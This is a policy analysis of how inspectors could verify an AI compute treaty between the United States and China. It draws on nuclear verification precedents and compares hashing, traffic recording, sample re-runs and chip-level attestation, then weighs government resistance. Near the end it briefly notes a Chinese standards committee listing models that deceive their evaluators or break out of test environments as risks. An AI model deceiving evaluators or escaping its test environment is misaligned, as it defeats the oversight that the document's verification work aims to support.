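The closest precedent for a military exemption is in the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement. A state that has given up nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as fueling a submarine's reactor. It must promise not to use the uranium in a weapon and must keep the agency informed of how much it has withdrawn, but it doesn't have to reveal classified details of the submarine. No state used this right for decades, but Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered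 submarines, have since begun discussing arrangements with the agency.

An AI agreement could copy this rule by recording how many chips entered an exempt site. When the uranium comes back under inspection, the IAEA can measure it again and would notice if some were missing. But a chip looks the same after training a forbidden model, and the host can keep the model.

Separating military work from commercial work would be a less drastic remedy. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could then enter commercial halls without meeting military tenants, and the agreement could set stricter limits on access to military halls. Separation might also protect civilians. Balents (2026) argues in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that once a data center contributes meaningfully to military activity,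 hosting commercial work beside it becomes a liability. But separation would also mark the buildings used for military work as targets.

It would also do little to hide how much computing a country could mobilize. The Department of War's strategy is to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in AI computing. As long as the armed forces count on those companies' chips in a crisis, logs from a purely commercial hall will reveal part of the military's reserve. The host could demand a right to stop the logs in a crisis, much as START let either side suspend inspections while its forces dispersed. But the other side would then lose its warning of large training runs when it was most worried about them.

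## Can inspectors confirm compliance without learning the secrets?

Separating military from commercial work would keep inspectors away from some secrets, but the commercial data halls contain secrets too. Nuclear scientists faced a similar problem with warheads, because anyone who examines a warhead closely learns something about how to build one. They designed machines that examine the warhead and show inspectors only the answer to an agreed question. Several proposals for checking AI workloads use the same approach.

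### A detector with two lights

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had large amounts of plutonium left over from weapons, some of it still in classified shapes. From 1996 to 2002 they worked with the IAEA on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to put this plutonium under permanent international inspection. Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they needed a new method because the agency's normal inspections dealt with peaceful nuclear material.

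Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons. The gamma-ray energies show which forms of plutonium are present, and the pattern of neutrons shows roughly how much there is. A full recording of this radiation could also help an expert work out how the component is built. Many IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help those countries get such weapons. The United States and Russia therefore had a legal reason as well as a military one to hide the recordings. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea 2001) adds that the IAEA still had to reach a credible and independent finding.

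According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna research center VCDNP, the scientists settled on three attributes to check: whether the container held plutonium, which forms of plutonium it held, and how much. The detectors would sit behind an information barrier, the kind of equipment that might have prevented the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk. A computer inside the barrier would compare each reading with an agreed value and turn on a green or red light. If the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms, the light would be green for both 2.1 and 4 kilograms, so inspectors wouldn't learn the exact amount.

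### Why both sides have to trust the same box

The host worries that the box contains a hidden recorder, while the inspectors worry that it shows a green light regardless of what is in the container. The inspectors can't check the result by looking at the measurement, because the box is designed to hide it.

American scientists showed a Russian delegation one way to build trust in a measuring system that can hide its readings. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the readings visible, so everyone could see that the system worked. Then they switched it to secure mode, in which lights gave the result, and measured a real nuclear weapon component. Afterward, the Russians chose one of the unclassified samples to be measured again in secure mode, to show that the lights still gave the right answer. The Americans also demonstrated that the system shut down if someone tried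 to breach the barrier protecting the readings.

A demonstration like this is good evidence that the detectors work, but weaker evidence that the electronics have no hidden function, because a hidden function would presumably stay inactive while visitors watched. Inspectors can reduce that risk by choosing one of several identical boxes at random to use and taking another apart.

The Trilateral Initiative showed that rival weapons scientists could design such equipment together. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) has authors from two American weapons laboratories, the IAEA and two Russian institutes. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) records 98 joint events in six years. The effort ended when politics changed in Washington and Moscow. Scientists kept working on the method and demonstrated a prototype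 in 2009, but inspectors have not used it routinely under any treaty.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Three green lights would show that a container held weapon plutonium, but not that it held a warhead. Inspectors could check for more attributes, but *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that any list of attributes specific enough to describe a real warhead may itself be secret.

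Inspectors could instead compare each object with a template, a warhead they already believe is real. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of methods for proving a claim without revealing anything else, explains the idea with photographic film. Before the inspectors arrive, the host records a negative image of the warhead on two films and seals them in boxes. Radiation then passes through each object onto a film. If the object matches the negative, the two images cancel and the film comes out a flat gray, which contains no information about the design.

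A host could try to make a special film for a fake warhead, so the inspectors choose at random which film goes with which object. A host that cheats this way has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, so its chance of getting through ten rounds undetected is 1 in 1,024.

Researchers in Princeton built a version that uses neutrons, with detectors that form bubbles where neutrons hit them. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key parts of the method. The method's advantage over the Trilateral Initiative's box is that the equipment never measures the secret, so there is no recording to protect afterward.

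The 2017 experiment tested a different technique, which responds to the particular isotopes in an object, so it should catch a copy with the right shape but the wrong material. The paper stresses that every comparison depends on the template being a real warhead, a problem that better detectors can't solve. Inspectors might pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes there, but the host would have to let them follow it from a working base to the test.

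### Four checks on computing

Harack and colleagues apply the same idea to data centers. Their ideal, which they call verifiable confidential computing, would let a host prove that all its computations obeyed the rules while keeping those computations private. They accept that no real system will be perfect. The table compares four methods that could come close.

| Method | What the inspector receives | What stays hidden | What hardware must be trustworthy |
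|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records of chip use | A short code for each record, and the few records the inspector asks to open | All the other records | Meters that show whether the records are complete |
| Traffic recorder | Codes for the data entering and leaving the site | The data | Each side's own processors, and optical parts that both can examine |
| Re-running samples | "Match" or "no match" for each sample | Code, training data and model weights | A small data center that both sides guard |
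| Checks built into chips | A signed certificate that a particular program ran | The data the program used | The host's AI chips, and the companies that made them |

### Sealed records

All four methods can use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the whole code, and nobody can practically work backward from the code to the file. A host could write a record of each job its chips ran, send the inspectors the record's 32-byte hash and keep the record itself. If the inspectors later ask to see a certain day's record, they can hash it and compare the codes, so the host can't rewrite the record undetected after learning what they suspect.

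The host should mix a long random number into each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an inspector who knew the format could work out the chip count by hashing every plausible value and checking which hash matched.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a working software prototype that tracks warheads with sealed records and uses mathematical proofs to show that the hidden records meet a rule. It combines hash functions, including one from a Russian standard, so that both countries can trust the result. The prototype has run only in simulations of an inspection system. According to the paper, adapting it to China or India would take more study of how those countries manage their warheads.

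Hashing is a mature technology and takes almost no computing power. But a record may already be false when it is sealed, so inspectors need an independent measurement of what the chips did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested one in November 2026. The experimenter clamped a probe to a chip's power supply, recorded the current during declared work, and trained software to raise an alarm when the current looked different. The software caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training on the test day and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

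This is a good result for one chip running a small model. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. They would also need temporary access to the host's chips to record what normal work looks like. The raw current readings could reveal the timing and type of each job, so the host would want a computer behind a barrier to analyze them.

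### Recording traffic without reading it

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that would hash everything passing between a data center and the outside world. The inspectors' side would receive the hashes, and the host would keep the data for an agreed period. When challenged, the host would send selected pieces of the data to a separate secure facility, where a computer would check them.

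The design avoids relying on a single box that both sides must trust. One processor in the gateway belongs to the inspectors and calculates the hashes. Because it reads the host's data to do this, the host needs to know that only hashes leave the building. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, gives the host a copy of every message sent to the inspectors. The host calculates the same hashes and checks that they match. Other splitters let the inspectors check that the host hasn't altered the messages on the way out.

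Some network messages need random numbers, and neither side would trust numbers the other picked. Each side's device therefore picks a number and sends a sealed version of it. After both have done so, the devices open the numbers and combine them. Neither side could have chosen the result, because each had to pick its number before seeing the other's.

The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than their time. It also estimates that storage would add little to the cost of a data center, even one with more than 100,000 chips. These estimates may be right, since banks and armed forces already use similar components, but nobody has tested the complete gateway. A simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100,000. The authors argue that production-grade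 software would close the gap, citing a Google system in which one server can handle 37,000 megabits a second. They say security specialists still need to test the design.

The gateway would also monitor only the links in and out of the building. It works only if data has no other way out, so people would have to inspect and guard the site. Recording the traffic between the chips would show more of what they did, but Baker and colleagues warn that the most complete version would require companies to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

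### Re-running work in a shared data center

Matching hashes show that the host has produced the same file it sealed earlier. To find out whether the file describes real work, someone has to re-run part of the work, using the host's code, data and model weights.

Baker and colleagues propose confirming compliance in a trusted cluster with an inner and an outer layer of security. The inspectors' side supplies and guards the computers so that it can trust the results. The host controls the space around them, supervises the operators, searches everyone who leaves and blocks radio signals, perhaps by building the room inside a metal cage. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides build and secure together, in which neither can read the other's data.

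Random samples can be enough. The gateway paper gives a formula for the chance of finding at least one false record:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)

Suppose that each record covers an equal share of the work at a site with 100,000 H100 chips, and that every false record fails its check. If 1 percent of the records were false, the site could hide a little over 10²⁵ operations a year, about the size of a run that might have to be declared. By the formula, 320 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Under a stricter treaty that banned runs above 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would need 3,200 checks to have the same chance, because false records making up only about 0.1 percent of the total could hide a banned run.

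By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 1.6 trillion weights needs about as much memory as 320 H100s hold. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use, those chips would cost about $10 million. They would take about 52 minutes to repeat ten seconds of work by 100,000 chips. At that rate, the 320 checks would take 12 days and the 3,200 checks nearly four months. The chips are therefore cheap compared with the site they would check, though getting answers quickly would take more of them. Guarding the building could easily cost more than the hardware.

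Limiting the answers to "match" or "no match" protects the weights very well, because each answer contains at most one bit of information. Ten thousand answers a day would reveal at most 1,250 bytes, and at that rate extracting a 3.2-terabyte model would take seven million years.

The limit does much less to protect short secrets. Ten yes-or-no questions about a model's size could narrow 1,024 possibilities to one. The host therefore has to control which questions the inspectors ask as well as the length of the answers. This is harder under a treaty that requires safety tests, because a company that sees the tests in advance could prepare its model to pass them. Under the reference agreement, the test can be public, and only the choice of samples has to be a surprise.

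The two sides would also disagree about which chips to use. Re-running Chinese work on Huawei chips would give the closest match, but American inspectors might not trust those chips. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on the inspectors' own hardware and checking that the results roughly match. Imitating the host's chips in software would take far more computation; one expert they interviewed estimated around 10,000 times as much.

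Exact matches have become easier to achieve for inference. The gateway paper reports that trained models can give identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek published software designed to produce identical results for a leading model with little loss of speed. Published proposals for training still rely mostly on approximate matches, which leave more room for argument. No jointly guarded data center for these checks is known to exist.

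### Checks built into the chips

A host would need less outside equipment if its own chips could prove what they had done. Many recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which cloud companies sell to customers who don't want the provider to see their data. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to protect an area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip also measures the software running there and signs the result. Each participant checks the signature itself and sends its data into the protected area only if every measurement matches what it expected.

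An inspector would receive a certificate showing that the agreed program had run and produced a certain result. The added cost is small if the chips already have the feature, and the UK AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic used it for confidential safety tests. The pilot's participants were cooperating, but two rivals would each have to trust the chip's manufacturer and all the software inside the protected area.

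Two reports published in the same month judge this method differently. Harack and colleagues emphasize that some leading chips already have the feature, which could allow a quick start. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could break it. They cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features of this kind. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Epoch AI's more recent count of the world's frontier chips is about five times that number.

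Baker and colleagues' argument is the stronger one when the agreement is between Washington and Beijing. The chips would come from companies in one of the rival countries or its partners, and Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and production. Harack and colleagues themselves say that nobody can examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

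*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the method needs more research before governments could rely on it. Citing an earlier source, it also says the feature does not yet work across many AI chips at once, as large training runs require, though Nvidia has suggested that a later generation would support this. Harack and colleagues say that adding new checks to chips would take several years, while separate devices might take only months of concentrated work. A lab at Oxford expected to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and proof-of-concept systems after that, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*.

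### When harmless answers add up

Even if every device works, a rival could combine many harmless answers, as Daley warns. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company has just started training its next leading model. The inspectors' monthly report then lists more checks than usual at one site, which is three times as likely if training has started. That raises the chance to 25 percent. A satellite image also shows all the cooling units running, and the company has stopped advertising for engineers who prepare training data. If each of these two clues is also three times as likely after training starts, and all three clues are independent, the chance rises to 75 percent.

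None of the clues is secret, and no device has leaked anything. Real clues overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a treaty would supply new clues every month for years. Sealed data can provide clues too. If the gateway sent one hash for each message, the number of hashes would show how busy the site was. A device could hide this by sending one hash per second, regardless of how much data had passed.

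Stored data could also reveal more in the future than it does when inspectors collect it. The data exchanged for the 1988 nuclear tests could improve American estimates of earlier Soviet explosions. Similarly, better software might one day identify the jobs behind ten years of stored power readings. A rival might also keep an encrypted file and hope to break the encryption later. Hashes are safer to hand over because they don't contain the file. But if part of a record leaked years later, anyone with its old hash could prove that the leak was genuine, unless the random number used in the hash stayed secret.

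### Limits the host can check

The best reply to this objection is to limit what the inspectors' side collects, keeps and shares. The host can verify some of these limits much better than others.

The host can check what information leaves the building. The gateway's splitter lets the host see every message, and a shared data center can have a single exit for information. Baker and colleagues add that the host can often predict part of what the inspectors will learn, then ensure that the rest of the output is too small to hide much else.

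A host can't verify that a foreign government has deleted data it has received. Requiring inspectors to erase power readings after 30 days therefore gives the host little protection if the readings have gone to Washington or Beijing. If the readings stay in the shared data center, both sides can watch someone destroy the disks. A host also can't verify compliance with limits on sharing, such as an OPCW order that its staff keep what they learn confidential.

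The two governments could also agree to combine reports. Weekly results from 12 sites would give a rival 624 reports a year to analyze, while one national result each quarter would give it four. But warnings would come later, since a forbidden run that began just after one report might go unreported for three months. As a compromise, the governments could agree to combined reports normally and an immediate notice when a check fails.

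The remaining risk a government will accept depends on the secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme that suits road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets. A company might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model weights leak, but an intelligence agency might refuse those odds for a model trained on reports from its sources.

### A warhead stays the same, but a workload changes

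A warhead's design may not change for decades, so scientists can spend years agreeing on one test and then use it on every warhead of that type. AI companies change their software constantly and often buy new chips. If inspectors recorded what normal work looked like in January, comparing June's work with that record might produce false alarms, and the host would have to let them make a new one. Each time they did, the host could leave something out or the inspectors could learn more than they need to.

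Warhead inspectors need to identify an object in front of them, while data center inspectors need to know what thousands of chips did over several months. Computing does have an advantage, because the host can save an exact copy of past work and run it again, whereas a nuclear test can't be repeated exactly. Harack and colleagues argue that digital verification need not be harder than physical verification, since the internet already depends on cryptographic checks between strangers. That is a fair point about the mathematics, but most of the unsolved problems are in the hardware.

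Failed checks would also be more common. If honest work failed one check in 1,000, inspectors making 3,200 checks a year would have about three false alarms. They could not tell from a red light alone whether they had found cheating or a software error. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from asking for an explanation to more intrusive checks on the work in question. A failed check could therefore expose more of the host's secrets, so the host needs to know before signing how much access it would have to give.

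An information barrier works only when the fact that proves compliance can be separated from the fact the host wants to hide. In experiments, a warhead's identity can be separated from its design. Inspectors can probably confirm whether a training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations without learning the training method. The host can't hide the date of a large run, however, because the reference agreement requires each side to announce such runs in advance. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Such tools may eventually protect weights and code, but they can't protect a company's timetable if the treaty requires the company to declare it.

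If no available check gives enough assurance, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the host to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This check would reveal almost nothing, because a chip without power has no workload to protect, but the host would lose the use of the chips.

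## Would governments resist compute inspections more than past ones?

Governments would probably resist listing their data centers or having their chips counted about as much as they resisted similar checks on missiles. They would probably resist checks on what the chips are computing considerably more. Protective equipment can reduce how much sensitive information a host reveals, but the host still has to decide to let a rival in. No government has faced that decision for a data center, so these forecasts rest on past treaties and on how governments and companies have treated milder kinds of access.

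### The case that nuclear negotiators already solved this

In 2023 Baker, working mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, asked whether AI inspections would face any objection that nuclear negotiators had not already overcome. Baker listed the pressures that shaped nuclear talks, including secrecy, cost, sovereignty and reluctance to pass new laws. Baker considered an obstacle manageable if a nuclear inspection system had faced a similar or larger one but was still adopted and worked.

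Nearly all states tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy plants are. States have also accepted inspectors and video cameras close to sensitive centrifuges. Even if engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing data, governments might still dislike having foreigners near their secrets, but Baker points out that they accepted this in the nuclear case.

Baker roughly calculates that data center inspections would cost about the same as IAEA inspections or less, including the work lost during visits. This assumes that the rules cover only large-scale training and that nobody can use ordinary consumer chips to get around them.

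Baker recommends starting small on law and precedent. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and governments at the time would have treated an unannounced inspection as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. During the 1960s, the safeguards expanded to all the nuclear plants a state declared. After the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons program, dozens of states gave the agency new powers to look for undeclared plants. Resistance can therefore fall a long way, although in this case it took decades and an alarming failure of the safeguards.

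Two other facts support Baker's view. Data centers hold no nuclear deterrent, so an inspector who counted every chip could not help an enemy destroy a country's ability to retaliate. Outsiders such as tenants, landlords and repair contractors also visit many data centers already, while missile bases have no commercial tenants. The second point is weaker for data centers where a leading company trains its own models and employs its own guards.

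Baker's conclusion depends on preparations that governments have not finished. The 2023 argument relied on checks built into chips, but in later work Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could break the security features now available.

The test for "manageable" also counts only inspection systems that states adopted, so an obstacle that passes the test can still block another agreement. Fear of espionage was manageable in the INF Treaty, but it had helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 test ban.

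Baker acknowledges that governments negotiated nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons could do, while some of the dangers of AI were still speculative in 2023. Governments might therefore accept less cost and intrusion to prevent those dangers. That difference may have narrowed, since a Chinese standards committee now lists as risks models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express. But nuclear inspectors never had to establish what a computer was doing, and Baker leaves open whether AI inspectors could do so without seeing more secrets than nuclear inspectors do.

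### The case that compute is harder

Because a chip can run almost any program, compute seems to fall in the "dead zone" of Vaynman and Volpe's theory, where military use is hard to tell from civilian use and the technology is common in both. Military and commercial data centers can use the same chips from the same factories. An operator can switch a chip between civilian and military work by loading different software, whereas converting a civilian aircraft factory to military production takes far longer.

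Vaynman and Volpe's data can't confirm this placement because it excludes components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the excluded technologies would have scored as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no agreement limits them. Including them would have seemed to support the theory. But states have had little to gain from limiting microprocessors in general, so the lack of a treaty on them doesn't show that inspections were the obstacle.

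They expect that any sign of military use will lie deep in an AI system's code, and that states will refuse to show the code because it could expose other military systems or commercial products. They suggest that governments limit how states use AI instead of what they possess.

The reference agreement covers every training run above a threshold, whether military or civilian, so inspectors don't have to tell the two apart. They have the easier task of telling a large training run from everything else the chips might be doing, but they may be close to many unrelated secrets while they check.

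Compute may therefore belong in different zones depending on the level of access. A large data center, like a warship, is easy to recognize and part of a widely used technology. States have limited such technologies by relying on their own intelligence or keeping inspections narrow. The Korean armistice allowed inspectors to check incoming weapons only at named ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go. The workload inside a data center fits the dead zone much better, because outsiders can't easily identify it and inspecting it closely exposes other work.

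Daley also places compute between two of the older technologies, fixed missiles and biotechnology. A training cluster resembles a missile silo because it is a large installation with a visible power supply, and its chips come from a few suppliers. It also resembles a biotechnology plant because the same equipment may serve permitted research, commercial products and intelligence agencies.

### Why doubts could increase the demand for access

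Daley also describes how resistance could grow after negotiations begin. A host that fears espionage shares less data, which leaves the other side less sure that the host is complying. Critics on that side then demand stronger proof before they will support the treaty. Stronger proof requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the host's fear of espionage. Better AI tools could make this worse, because analysts could use them to extract more secrets from the same data.

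The debate over the nuclear test ban was similar. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. How well this would hide a test depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favorable to cheating and argued that any remaining chance of undetected cheating was too much.

Domestic politics can also lead a country to demand more access than its inspectors need. According to Baker, the chief US negotiator of New START thought verifying the treaty no longer required missile flight-test data, but some senators insisted on getting the data because it had been central to START. An American senator who didn't trust a chip count might similarly demand samples of network traffic, and American companies would then have to give equivalent samples to Chinese inspectors.

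The need for faster inspections could put more pressure on host countries. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states under its strongest inspection agreements. Governments can tolerate such delays partly because a bomb program usually takes years. A company can finish a large training run in months, so governments would need answers sooner to have any warning, and the host country would have less time to negotiate which sensitive items inspectors may not see.

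### What the leading state would gain

Inspections that warn each side of the other's training runs appeal most to states that don't expect to win the AI race outright. Suppose the leading state values a lasting advantage in AI at 100 and reliable warning of its rival's training runs at 2. Each percentage point that inspections took off its chance of securing that advantage would be an expected loss of 1. It should therefore accept inspections that reduce the chance by one point and refuse those that reduce it by five.

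The leading AI model changes often, but Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones. Although no American company can count on leading next year, the American government has better reason to expect that one of them will. Daley doubts that a confident leader would accept monitoring, and that doubt therefore applies more strongly to Washington than the turnover among companies suggests.

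The two presidents' statements in November 2026 fit this pattern. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States led the world in AI and opposed any "globalist" regulation that could restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's appeal was general, however, and supporting coordination is much easier than opening a data center to inspectors.

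### Where the resistance would come from

The table compares six reasons to resist inspections. The last column is inference, because there have been no treaty inspections of data centers.

| Source of resistance | Missile bases | Chemical plants | AI data centers (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military harm** | High, especially from locating mobile launchers | Low at most commercial plants | Low in purely commercial halls, high where military work runs |
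| **Commercial harm** | Low, except at private factories such as Magna | High, from exposing processes and customers | Very high, from exposing methods and weights |
| **Sovereignty** | Strong until the late 1980s | Strongest for challenge inspections | Strong, especially for visits at short notice |
| **Company influence** | Small | Large, but the industry supported the treaty | Large, with no settled industry position |
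| **Reciprocity** | Close, because both sides had similar bases | Partial, because industries differ in size | Uneven, because companies keep different things secret |
| **Expected gain** | Limits on missiles aimed at each side | A ban on weapons with few military uses, plus easier trade | Warning of large runs, worth less to a confident leader |

Commercial harm is the clearest reason to expect more resistance than at missile bases. Inspectors add to that risk because a competitor would want to hire someone who can understand a training run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, so under a similar rule every AI inspector would eventually be looking for another job. Banning them from working for AI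 companies afterward would protect secrets but make recruitment even harder.

The choice of inspectors could also increase resistance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two sides inspected each other 95 percent of the time, so a joint secretariat like the one in the reference agreement would be unusual. If Washington and Beijing followed the usual practice, each would have to admit the other's officials, whom it has most reason to suspect of spying.

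Companies could oppose inspections directly, as the chip industry did with a bill on tracking exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

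Governments may share these commercial interests. In the nuclear talks, major uranium producers opposed inspections of uranium mining, and Baker finds that states worried most about checks on the parts of the supply chain they led. If that pattern holds, the United States would worry most about checks on its advanced chips and leading models.

Reciprocity can reduce this kind of resistance. During the nonproliferation talks, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would disadvantage their nuclear industries. The nuclear-weapon states volunteered to let the IAEA inspect their own commercial plants, which reportedly did much to ease that fear. An AI agreement could likewise open comparable sites in both countries. But two equally large data centers can hold very different secrets, especially if only one company keeps its weights closed.

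### Resistance at each step

In this table, the third column describes what past states accepted, and the last column is inference.

| Step | Closest past access | What states accepted | Expected resistance compared with the past (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Location** | Lists of missile bases and nuclear plants | Rivals exchanged lists of bases, and nearly all states declared nuclear plants | Similar, but higher for hidden or military sites |
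| **2. Chip count** | Counting missiles and checking serial numbers | Repeated visits to working bases | Similar in commercial halls, higher in military ones |
| **3. Power and use totals** | Uranium accounts and counts of missiles leaving a factory | Regular reports and continuous monitoring at some sites | Somewhat higher, because the readings reveal demand and military surges |
| **4. Network traffic** | Missile flight-test data and signals at nuclear test sites | Limited data exchanges, and devices to block unrelated signals | Higher, and much higher if the taps record content |
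| **5. Workload checks** | Measuring weapon parts behind an information barrier | Demonstrations, but no routine treaty use | Higher, unless both sides trust the equipment |
| **6. Code and weights** | Designs of warheads and centrifuges | Treaties kept these designs from inspectors | Highest, with refusal likely between rivals |

Resistance would probably increase most at the fourth step. In the first three steps, inspectors would measure how many chips there are and how much work the chips do, much as they have counted missiles and weighed uranium for decades. From the fourth step onward, inspectors would look at how the work is organized or at the work itself. Past treaties were usually designed to keep inspectors from seeing anything similar.

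Two developments could change these estimates. Attacks like Iran's could make governments more reluctant to list their data centers, particularly if they move the important ones underground. A reliable information barrier could make a workload check easier to accept than a detailed record of network traffic. The check uses more sensitive material, but the host cares about what leaves the building, and a result of "match" or "no match" reveals less than months of traffic data.

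Inspectors can't resolve every compliance question with only the access that governments would resist least, but Baker's strategy of starting with an incomplete system would let both sides gain experience before they accept more access. The IAEA's history shows the danger of never expanding such a system. Its original standard agreements concentrated on declared plants, and Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all built secret ones while those agreements were in force.

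Inspection systems can be slow to change. The IAEA could introduce some new equipment by majority vote, but wider inspection powers needed approval from each country, which took years longer. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by giving its secretariat authority to add new checks. But a host might resist a chip count more strongly if it expected a demand for its code to follow. A treaty with fixed limits on access would therefore be easier to sign, although it would be harder to improve later.

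### China's complaint about Nvidia chips

China has already objected to the possibility of a rival's monitoring equipment inside its data centers. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

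Location is the least sensitive of the six steps, so the risk of revealing it probably doesn't explain China's objection on its own. Chinese officials would not have controlled the tracker or been able to examine the whole chip, and the United States was offering nothing similar in return. The objection is evidence that China would resist checks that depend on American hardware, but weaker evidence that it would resist visits by inspectors whom its officials could escort and search. China also wanted to rely less on American chips, so the objection may have had a commercial purpose.

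### American demands for access abroad

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. The version a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows several options, such as location signals or "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a buyer could move chips out before a scheduled audit. Missile inspectors avoided this problem by giving only a few hours' notice of which base they would visit.

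In November 2026 the Trump administration was discussing this and two related chip bills with Congress but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had cleared all three to go into the annual defense bill, though they were not yet law, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful effort, with White House support, to remove a different chip measure from that year's defense bill. The company lost much of its influence after a scandal linked its chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy. Industry opposition can therefore delay access rules, but a political shock can quickly weaken that opposition.

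The Chip Security Act is good evidence that many American lawmakers think it reasonable to demand chip counts and location checks from other countries. But its audits would take place only abroad, so the act is weak evidence that they would accept foreign inspectors at home. In the INF talks, American officials narrowed their demands once they faced the prospect of the same rules at home.

Foreign buyers have accepted some American conditions in exchange for chips. A law firm's advisory on Mondaq says the 2025 deals to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia included strict security and reporting requirements. It also advises data center operators to know which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and what they are used for, because US export rules can apply to foreign companies. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the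 chips, whichever is greater.

Nvidia has since said it will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. These providers get chips in return, whereas the reference agreement offers China only warning. Offering China chips as well might reduce its resistance, but it would conflict with Washington's effort to keep the best ones out of the country. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments still disagreed over chips and export controls after their November summit.

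### Regulators and invited evaluators

The European Union has claimed more intrusive powers. Article 92 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models with help from independent experts it appoints. The Commission can request access to a model through its software interface (API) or other technical means, including source code. An American company could therefore have to show European officials some of the material in the sixth step.

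Chinese regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company while it develops a model.

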